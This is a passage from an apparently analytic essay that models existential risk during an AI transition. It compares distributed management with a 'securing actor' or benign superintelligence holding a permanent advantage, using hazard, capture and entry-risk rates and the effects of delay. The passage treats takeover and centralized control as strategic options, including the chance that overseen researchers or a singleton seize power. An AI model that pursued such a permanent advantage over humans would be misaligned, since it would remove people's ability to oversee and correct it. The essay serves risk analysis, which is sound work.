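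The essay allows that some danger might remain after the transition unless a benign superintelligence gained a permanent advantage over all competitors. This caveat matters because building a safe system does not stop someone else from building an unsafe one 50 years later. Without a securing actor, preventing that depends on whether good AI systems are better at defence than bad ones are at attack. If they are, the danger is mostly limited to the transition; otherwise it is permanent and h stays high.

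The essay gives a 5% or 10% chance that something, perhaps a benign singleton or the settlement of space, will ensure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement. Carl Shulman is more optimistic. EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes him as saying that if civilization survives, the rate of catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries. One of his reasons is that wealth and technology will make people immune to natural disasters, though Thorstad would say these are only the smallest part of the risk.

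### Using a delay to reach safety

The model can also include s, the yearly chance of reaching a permanent state in which the risk is close to zero. The chance of entering a bad permanent state is already part of h and g. Under distributed management, the chance of reaching the safe state before a catastrophe is s / (s + h). If s is 0.1% and h is 0.2%, this chance is 33%.

A lasting exit with the same s, a g of 0.05% and an entry risk of 20% would reach safety first 53% of the time. If the order decays after 200 years on average and the problem returns, the figure is again 33%, so taking the entry risk would achieve almost nothing. The chance of reaching safety rises to 39% if the order's rulers double the rate of progress towards a permanent solution while it lasts, and falls to 24% if they suppress the research that might produce one. With suppression, the chance would be only 30% even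 if there were no entry risk, because humanity would have spent two centuries exposed to the dangers of central control without getting any closer to safety.

This changes the earlier conclusion about decay. If neither arrangement can ever reach safety, any reduction in risk is worth something, so a securing actor is useful even if it only keeps risk down. But if safety is attainable, an actor that only keeps risk down can do harm by obstructing progress toward it. A securing actor that froze all technology to avoid difficult decisions would cause this harm. One that kept a small, closely watched group of researchers working on safe AI might avoid it, but would give those researchers the knowledge and opportunity to take over.

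There is little evidence about which arrangement would have the higher s. A single authority could take its time and require every laboratory to share its safety research. Competing laboratories might try more ideas and find more of one another's mistakes. The atomic monopoly is no guide here, because nuclear weapons became slightly better managed but never became safe under anyone's control.

### Waiting, failed attempts and rivals' reactions

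In the model, people decide immediately, and only once, whether to attempt the exit. In practice, they could wait until they understood AI better and could attempt it more safely. If the order would last, each year of waiting adds a risk of h − g, so waiting is worthwhile while the entry risk is falling by more than (h − g) × (1 − p) a year. With the original numbers, that is 0.12 percentage points. If ten years of preparation would cut the entry risk from 20% to 15%, the wait is well worthwhile. If the order is going to decay anyway, waiting adds no risk in the long run, because people can gain the same delay later. But Russell believed that waiting made forcible entry more dangerous, and where the entry risk is rising, it is better to act at once under the same rule.

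Most attempts might also fail, as the Baruch Plan did, and leave the world roughly as it was. The entry risk should be measured only among attempts that change something, because including the others makes it look too low. Suppose that half of all attempts come to nothing, 20% end in disaster and 30% succeed. Among the attempts that change anything, 40% end in disaster. That is above the 30% break-even for a decaying order, so the attempt is not worth making, even though the 20% for all attempts is below the break-even.

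The rates are also unlikely to be independent. A securing actor that took power by threatening its rivals would probably have both a higher entry risk and a higher chance of later capture than one that came to power by treaty, since someone who wins by threats may not give power back. Defenders of centralization therefore can't assume that it would combine the speed of a forcible takeover with the mild government of a negotiated one. The model also counts extinction and permanent tyranny as equally bad, so people who think tyranny is worse would need to give it extra weight in g and p.

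The hazard rate h also changes while someone prepares an exit. If rivals respond by speeding up their own projects or attacking data centres, everybody faces more danger before the exit begins. Twenty years of preparation that doubled h from 0.2% to 0.4% would have the same effect as raising the entry risk from 20% to 23%. If the planners then became too afraid to make the attempt, the world would have run that extra risk for nothing.
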